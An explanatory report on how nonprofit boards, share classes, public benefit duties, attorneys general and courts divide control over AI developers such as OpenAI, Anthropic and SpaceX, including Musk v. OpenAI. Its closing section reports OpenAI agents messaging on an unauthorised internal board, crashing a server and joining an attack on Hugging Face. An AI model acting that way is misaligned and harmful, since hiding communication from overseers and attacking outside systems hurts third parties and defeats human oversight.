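# How nonprofit boards, shareholders and regulators share control over AI developers

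## Who can decide what at an AI developer

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the United States they include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Alphabet, which owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and SpaceX, the rocket company, which owns the developer xAI. Several of them say they have a mission, a public purpose such as ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have written theirs into their charters. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the legal scholar Lévesque (2026) finds that all these missions share the idea that AI will affect society too broadly to be left to purely corporate incentives. Lévesque concludes that the companies end up following the market whatever their legal form.

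Testing that verdict requires knowing who holds which powers in and around each company. Boards, founders, charities, trusts, investors, suppliers, employees, courts and governments all hold some, and the mix differs between developers.

### The parts of a company

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who fund it or work for it. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court under its own name. Investors in a corporation receive shares, and an ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits and assets. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, a small group that oversees the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the organisation. According to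 *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the board's goal in the typical American company is to maximise value for the shareholders.

A charity, or nonprofit corporation, has a board and usually a chief executive, but no shareholders. Nobody may take its profits for themselves, and its directors owe their duty to the charity's purposes. With no shareholders to elect them, the directors commonly choose their own successors. A charity can still own part of a business or hold the right to appoint its directors. At OpenAI, for example, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business.

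OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary for-profit corporations.

Regulators are public bodies with the legal power to make or enforce rules for companies, and they don't need shares or a board seat to use it. In the US, each state's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, does some of this work by supervising charities and enforcing consumer law.

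### Owning shares and controlling a company

Shares in AI developers mostly don't carry equal votes, so whoever owns most of a developer doesn't necessarily control it.

SpaceX had about 8.25 billion Class A shares and 5.33 billion Class B shares in October 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class B shares therefore make up 39% of the stock but carry 87% of the votes. Elon Musk, the chief executive, holds most of the Class B shares. Someone who bought every Class A share would own 61% of SpaceX but could still be outvoted by the Class B holders on any ordinary vote. The Council of Institutional Investors complained to the company in June that Class B holders, voting separately, also elect 51% of the directors and keep that right as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026).

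Anthropic separates ownership from voting power further. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but neither stake has a vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one share that has no claim on profits but elects a majority of the board. OpenAI also separates ownership from control, with a simpler arrangement. When it reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but the Foundation appoints every director.

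Unequal voting rights also exist outside AI. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At most companies with unequal votes, a founder holds the extra power, but at OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that investors did not choose picks all or most of the board.

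### Five powers

"Control" covers at least five different powers, and it pays to keep them apart because different parties tend to hold them.

The power to choose directors is the broadest, since directors appoint the chief executive and can overrule almost any decision. The OpenAI Foundation can choose all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. Musk can choose all of SpaceX's directors. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Class B votes let him elect a majority of the board, and the combined votes of both classes let him elect the rest. But choosing directors doesn't give direct control over their decisions, because directors owe their duty to the company and must use their own judgment. Someone with this power who dislikes a decision has to persuade the directors or replace them.

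A veto is a narrower and quicker power. Its holder can block a single act without removing anyone, but cannot make the company act. OpenAI is again the clearest example among AI developers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware left the nonprofit with a veto on new model releases.

Legislators and founders also decide what directors must consider, legislators by writing company law and founders by writing a charter. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term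 benefit. The cover page does not rank the three, so two boards could face the same facts, make opposite decisions and both comply.

Directors' duties have little force unless someone can sue to enforce them, so the right to sue is a separate power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that, for a nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), shareholders can sue, but the people whom the company affects cannot, even though the directors must consider their interests. Shareholders who sue must also contend with the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. In practice, PBC status protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit but does much less to compel those who don't.

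The last form of control is punishment from outside. A regulator can fine a company, an attorney general can sue it, and people it has injured can claim compensation. None of them needs a position inside the company, and the company cannot use its charter to take away their powers. But they can act only if the company has arguably broken a law, and they usually act after the damage is done.

### Formal and practical control

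All five of these powers are formal control, meaning that a law, charter, share or contract gives a named party the right to decide. A party has practical control if it can get the decision it wants without such a right, for example by threatening to leave or to withhold money or computing capacity.

The best-known conflict between the two came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the authority to do so, and one of the directors later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees then threatened to quit in large numbers and take jobs at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing. Within days Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board. Neither Microsoft nor the staff could outvote the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate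 Governance* calls such groups "superstakeholders", meaning people and firms outside the boardroom that a start-up cannot do without and that also hold a large stake in its future profits.

Formal control still mattered, because it let the directors remove Altman. OpenAI also had no shareholders who could vote the directors out, so the settlement that replaced them needed their agreement. The people with practical control prevailed by making it too damaging for the directors to use their formal right. Their success also depended on circumstances that may not recur, above all a rich company ready to hire the entire staff at once.

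Suppliers have a less visible kind of leverage. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Lichtenberg reported from the company's prospectus. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of rivals they have invested in. This leverage is hard to measure from outside, because a board that gives way before anyone makes a threat leaves no record of it.

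### Releasing a model: who can start, stop, undo or punish

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and has to decide whether to release it.

The chief executive and senior staff start the process of releasing a model. Under authority delegated by the board, they choose the tests, propose a date and decide how much access to give. Shareholders do not vote on the release, because company law gives them a say over directors, mergers and changes to the charter, but not product launches. Investors can still press for an early date, and a business partner may have a contract that affects the model. For example, Transformer noted that OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models through 2032. This access does not give Microsoft a vote on when the models are released to the public.

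More parties can block a release than can start one. Any board can tell its chief executive to wait. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can require safety measures or halt a launch. Anthropic's trustees have no similar power among those listed on the company's S-1 cover page, which are to elect and remove directors. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and replacing them may take longer than launching a model. SpaceX's directors are unlikely to stop a release against Musk's wishes, because he elects them. A judge can issue an injunction, and the federal government can sometimes order a developer to stop a release. Engineers who refuse to finish the work, or a cloud provider that is slow to supply chips, can delay a release but have no right to forbid it.

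Whether anyone can reverse a release depends largely on how the developer provides access to the model. If customers use it over the internet, the company can switch it off, and a new board or a government order can later force it to do so. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model. Nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded, so a veto is useful only before publication.

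A board can also respond to a decision by dismissing the chief executive behind it. SpaceX is again the exception. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk, so he would have to vote for his own dismissal "as a mathematical matter", according to a letter from public pension officials quoted in Fortune (2026).

If the model does harm after its release, attorneys general and regulators can bring cases, and injured users can sue the company. Users cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting the public benefit, because that claim belongs to shareholders, who may well have profited from the release. Customers can leave, and investors can sell their shares. Most of these parties could not have stopped the launch, and their possible reactions restrain a developer only to the extent that its executives expect them and care about the consequences.

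### Five developers compared

Four of the five companies have shares that trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers in both sales got very little power over either company's board.

OpenAI has not gone public. It confidentially filed draft IPO paperwork in June 2026, with no date in mind (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). In early November, its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the company had settled on the first half of 2027 and cut the target for its current fundraising to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes,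 *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Large outside holders | Listed in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Microsoft, roughly 27% in October 2025 | No; expected in the first half of 2027 |
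| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the co-founders' special share has 50.1% of the vote on the rest | Amazon, 14.6%, and Google, 13.4%, both without votes | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Alphabet | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold ten-vote shares | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Yes, since 2004 (as Google) |
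| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders; the founder Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Yes, since 2012 (as Facebook) |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, through ten-vote Class B shares | Alphabet, which bought a stake in 2015 | Yes, since June 2026 |

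## What directors owe to a company's mission, and who can enforce it

A mission in a company's charter constrains the directors only if they have a duty to pursue it and somebody can sue them if they don't. Legal forms differ on both points, and the differences are clearest when different kinds of board face the same decision.

Suppose a developer's safety staff want three more months to test a finished model. The delay would cost the company $5 billion and might prevent a serious harm. The directors estimate a 10% chance of that harm, which would cost the company $10 billion in compensation and lost customers and do $50 billion of damage to other people. If the extra testing would remove the risk, the delay would save the company an expected $1 billion (10% of $10 billion) and everyone else $5 billion. The figures are only an illustration, and the important feature of the example is that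 most of the damage falls on people outside the company.

### Four duties and one delayed launch

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. They can spend money on other people's safety if they think it will eventually benefit shareholders, but they can't openly give up shareholder value for another goal. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), for example, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to protect the site's community culture.

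On the figures above, the delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and save them $1 billion, but the board could probably choose it anyway. Directors could argue that a disaster would bring hostile regulation or damage the company's reputation for years, and under the business judgment rule a court would rarely second-guess them. They would be at legal risk mainly if they recorded in the minutes that the delay would make shareholders poorer and that they were ordering it for the public's sake. The ordinary duty thus permits caution that directors can present as good for shareholders, but it doesn't require them to protect outsiders beyond obeying the law.

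Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can give the real reason for their decision. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require them to balance the interests of shareholders, affected people and the stated public benefit, but set no weights or order of priority. Directors can justify delaying the model by adding the $5 billion saved for outsiders to the $1 billion saved for the company and concluding that $6 billion outweighs $5 billion. They can also justify launching on the same figures by giving more weight to shareholders, or to the hospitals and businesses that would get the model three months sooner.

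Both boards would have done their duty, because section 365(b) accepts a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some sensible person could support. Directors can't launch without looking at the safety results, or because one of them has a side deal with a customer, but the section forbids very little else. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in shares can vote for the profitable option.

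A charity's directors must serve only its purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which cleared the way for OpenAI's reorganisation, requires directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", with loyalty and care. They can consider money only as a means to that end. If a delay caused a $5 billion loss, the Foundation would bear about $1.3 billion of it, based on its 26% stake in October 2025. Its directors can weigh that $1.3 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on its mission, against the harm the delay would prevent. They can't count the other $3.7 billion for its own sake, because Microsoft and the other investors would bear that loss. If the directors conclude that a delay would serve the mission better, they must support it.

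OpenAI Group is a PBC, so its board would normally balance all three interests, but paragraph 8 of the agreement describes an exception in the Group's charter. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the example, they would have to ignore the shareholders' $5 billion. The same restriction applies to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

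This is the strictest of the four duties, but it doesn't compel the board to wait. It prohibits only financial reasons for launching, so the directors could launch for another reason, such as letting people benefit from the model sooner. They could also argue that revenue serves the mission because OpenAI needs it to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Paragraph 8 doesn't settle how far they may take that argument, and it doesn't define a safety issue. A launch date is both a commercial and a safety question, so much depends on how the board classifies the decision.

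Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires every PBC's directors to balance competing interests, while OpenAI's rule forbids them to do so. The agreement relies on section 141(a) of the same law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. That may well be enough to make the rule valid, but nobody appears to have tested it in court.

### Who can take directors to court

Shareholders usually enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any compensation goes to the company. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) need a minimum holding to bring such a suit, while those of an ordinary corporation, according to Open Casebook, do not.

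Under section 367, shareholders who sue over the balancing duty must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. For a company on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Few households own that much of one company, but many pension funds do. Amazon and Google own far more than the minimum, and they qualify even though they have no votes, because section 367 doesn't distinguish between voting and non-voting shares.

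Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty in court much more easily once a company is listed. Until OpenAI Group lists, its shareholders need the full 2% to sue. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* puts the expected valuation at a listing at up to $1 trillion, and 2% of that is $20 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft hold enough, and a few other large investors might too. Once OpenAI lists, a $2 million holding will be enough.

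These suits are hard to win because the plaintiffs have to show that the decision failed the lenient test in section 365(b). Even if the plaintiffs win, the directors would rarely pay damages themselves. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders may also struggle to find evidence. The company must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

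The people the mission is meant to benefit can't sue to enforce it. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Without such a rule, anyone could sue Anthropic's directors, because the company's stated public benefit is for humanity. A patient waiting for a new drug could challenge a three-month delay in launching a model, and a neighbour who feared the model could challenge the launch.

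Charities have the same problem, since their beneficiaries are often the general public, so the law has the state attorney general act on the public's behalf. This gives OpenAI's mission a public enforcer, though the attorney general's authority is over the nonprofit.

It is less clear who could enforce the mission-only rule against the Group's directors. The California Attorney General can take disputes under the agreement to a court in San Francisco, but a single bad launch decision might not breach the agreement. A shareholder could perhaps sue over a breach of the charter, and section 367 might not apply to that suit, because it covers only the balancing duty. Either would need evidence that the directors had considered money, and directors who had done so would be unlikely to record it in the minutes.

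### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and now runs a competitor. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, according to Fortune (2025). He needed that condition because people who give to a charity without conditions usually can't sue over how it spends the money. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose, and that California's law on soliciting donations entitled him to sue. OpenAI replied that there was no basis for finding a trust under that law, MLex reported.

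Musk's case against OpenAI narrowed before it reached a jury. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had no standing to claim self-dealing by the board because neither was still involved in OpenAI. In January 2026 she sent the charitable-trust claim to trial, though she thought the evidence was unclear (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Ten days before the trial, she doubted she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*). A week later, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

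Three of Musk's dozens of claims went to trial on 27 April, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. He accused OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had gained wealth they had no right to keep. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end the company's for-profit status (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

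On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the suit (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Both main claims therefore fell outside the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and the jurors did not answer the questions about whether anyone had done wrong. The claim against Microsoft failed with the others. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims as untimely.

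Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026). By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case over his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026) in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. An appeal would probably depend on when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if he won the appeal, he would still have to prove that OpenAI had done something wrong.

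The jury therefore didn't decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. It also didn't rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Lawyers on both sides agreed that the verdict hadn't settled whether OpenAI had been loyal to its mission.

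Musk lost because he sued too late, and other donors could face the same problem. When a company moves away from its mission in small steps over ten years, there is no obvious time to sue. A donor who sues after the first step may not be able to show a breach, but by the time the breach is plain, the deadline may have passed.

### Is it a duty or only a permission?

All this supports the conclusion that a mission duty without an independent enforcer allows directors to pursue the mission but doesn't make them do it. When the PBC board launches the model against the advice of its safety staff, the people at risk can't sue. The shareholders can, but the launch has just spared them a $5 billion loss, and a shareholder who sued anyway would probably lose. The law would have protected the directors equally if they had delayed, so it does little to oblige them to choose either course.

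The attorney general can enforce the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, but attorneys general have limited staff and other responsibilities. California's attorney general also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The preamble to the 2025 agreement credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to the state.

Permission is still worth having because it protects directors who choose caution. When investors demand a launch, a PBC's directors can answer that the law requires them to consider other people. They can also ask staff for a written, honest estimate of the harm to outsiders, which an ordinary company's directors might prefer not to have on file. The protection matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. Ordinary directors who sell control must generally seek the best price, but a PBC's directors can weigh a higher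 bid against a lower one from a more careful buyer. Section 367 also protects them by stopping a shareholder with a very small stake from suing over every delay.

The reply is partly right, but it probably overstates the protection. The business judgment rule already covers most cautious decisions at ordinary companies, provided the directors can give some rationale based on long-term profit. Legal protection also helps only against lawsuits. OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to a charity when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but that didn't help them when staff threatened to leave.

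Giving the mission a stronger guardian also has risks. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians whom investors can't easily remove may harm both the investors and the mission.

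That is a good argument against giving guardians unlimited power to make decisions, but it is weaker against an enforcer who can only go to court, because that enforcer has to convince a judge that the directors broke a rule. Neither OpenAI Group nor Anthropic has such an enforcer for its whole mission. At OpenAI Group, the people best placed to enforce the mission-only rule are the Foundation's directors, who can dismiss any Group director who breaks it. But according to Local News Matters, the two boards had the same members except for one person in May 2026, so most Foundation directors would be enforcing the rule against themselves.

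## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, because investors would put in far more money than donors. The charity controlled the subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make up to 100 times their stake. Any profit above the caps would go to the charity, so it would receive most of the gain if OpenAI became worth many trillions of dollars.

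By 2025 Sam Altman wanted to drop the profit caps. In a post quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, he wrote that the caps had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong developers. He proposed "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI also argues that the new structure helps it raise capital and attract and keep staff.

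### How two attorneys general changed the plan

OpenAI's first plan went well beyond the caps and would have ended the charity's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An ordinary parent company can sell a subsidiary if its directors think the price is right, but a charity has less freedom because its assets must keep serving its charitable purpose. OpenAI had also pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

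The attorneys general of Delaware and California could hold OpenAI to that. Delaware's had authority because the charity is incorporated there, and California's because the charity operates and holds assets there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity. In April a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to halt the plan, mainly because they doubted the charity would get fair value. Two weeks later a group that included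 former employees objected to the charity's loss of control itself, Fortune reported.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Later that month, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition's petition advanced "serious misconceptions". Jennings credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Elon Musk's lawsuit and considerable public opposition added to the pressure for this change, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

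In late October 2025 both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object to the final plan, though neither endorsed it outright. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and give priority to safety. He also promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

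The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps. In return it received about 26% of OpenAI Group in ordinary stock and a warrant, which is a right to more shares later. The warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Critics disputed the terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company, Transformer reported. If OpenAI grows only moderately, the Foundation probably did well, since the caps might never have applied. It gave up the most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

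### What the Foundation can decide

The Foundation's control comes from a separate kind of share, OpenAI Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, whoever holds it has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the Foundation can also remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, describes the power to remove directors as "non-exclusive", which implies that somebody else can also dismiss them. Even then, only the Foundation could fill the empty seat.

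Class N stock also carries a veto. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of decision:

| Decision that needs approval | What the Group could do without the veto |
| --- | --- |
| Amending its corporate governance guidelines | Loosen the rules its own board works under |
| Amending the charter article that states the mission | Adopt a more commercial purpose |
| Selling the company or its material assets | Move the models to a company the Foundation doesn't control |
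| Issuing more Class N stock | Share out the power to appoint directors |
| Creating other stock that votes on directors, apart from some issues of Class B stock | Let investors elect the board |
| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder | Weaken the Foundation's rights one clause at a time |

Most of these vetoes protect the Foundation's control or the mission. They don't cover budgets, funding rounds, computing contracts or the choice of chief executive. Nor do they cover going public, unless the listing involves one of the six actions the Foundation can veto. To block a $100 billion computing contract, the Foundation would have to persuade the Group's directors or replace them.

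On safety, unlike on other matters, the Foundation can intervene in individual decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. OpenAI (2025) already described the committee as able to delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved. The October agreement strengthened this power by requiring OpenAI Group to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

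The agreement gives California's attorney general a smaller role. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a material cut in Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate and, if necessary, go to court, but not a veto. Senior staff of the Group must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

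### Selling the shares and keeping control

Because Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary stock, the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint every director. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar in the commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warns investors about this. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups that has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, to make OpenAI disclose such risks before it goes public. Buyers of OpenAI shares would be trusting their money to a company controlled by a charity that must put its mission above the share price and might no longer own any ordinary shares itself. The 21-day notice doesn't cover a sale of ordinary stock.

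Selling most of its OpenAI shares could help the Foundation pursue its mission, because its directors would no longer have to weigh halting a release against a large financial loss. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes at length from a New York Times report on a tax filing the newspaper obtained. According to the filing, the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion, of which about $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. It is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, and nearly all of its wealth depends on one company. If halting a release cut OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose some $14 billion on its equity alone, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its directors may treat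 that money as a means to the mission, so the potential loss gives them a respectable reason to hesitate.

It would also have more to spend. The Foundation has approved $1 billion of grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Not For Private Gain compares such sums with the 5% of assets that a private foundation must pay out each year, which for the Foundation would be more than $8 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the rule doesn't bind the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity.

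### Stopping a release when management objects

Suppose OpenAI's leadership wants to release a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The leadership accepts or rejects those recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees its decisions. In this example, the advisory group and the leadership are satisfied, but the SSC is not.

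The committee's mildest step is to ask for more test results before it completes its review, which can delay the launch without a confrontation. If the results don't reassure it, the committee can order a halt. The agreement lets it do so even if the model passed OpenAI's thresholds. Management could argue that the dispute is about timing or price and so falls outside "safety and security". OpenAI hasn't published the contract that would show what those words cover.

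Management might then appeal to OpenAI Group's directors. On safety questions, the directors are allowed to consider only the mission, and nothing in the California agreement lets them overrule the committee. If they released the model anyway, the Group would break its contract with the Foundation, which could sue or dismiss the directors. The threat of dismissal probably matters more, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than a launch.

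Management would do better to go through the Foundation's own board. A board can normally overrule its committees or change their members, and Altman has a seat on this one. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of OpenAI Group, so six of those nine could form a majority. They would be voting as charity directors, with a duty only to the mission. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't mention changes to its membership. If the attorney general thought the board had made the committee ineffective, the dispute would go to a court in San Francisco.

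The committee therefore has strong power over management but less over the board that created it. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 suggests that disputes haven't reached the board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data, and he recalled no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve management's proposals. It is weaker evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious dispute, because nobody has said which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how much they cost.

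### The first year

A much harder test had begun the day Kolter testified, when, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) began exchanging messages on an unauthorised internal board. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

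The committee's power to halt a release did not help, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees development, so it could have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the warning signs. No public information shows whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. California's attorney general sued over the attack in November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

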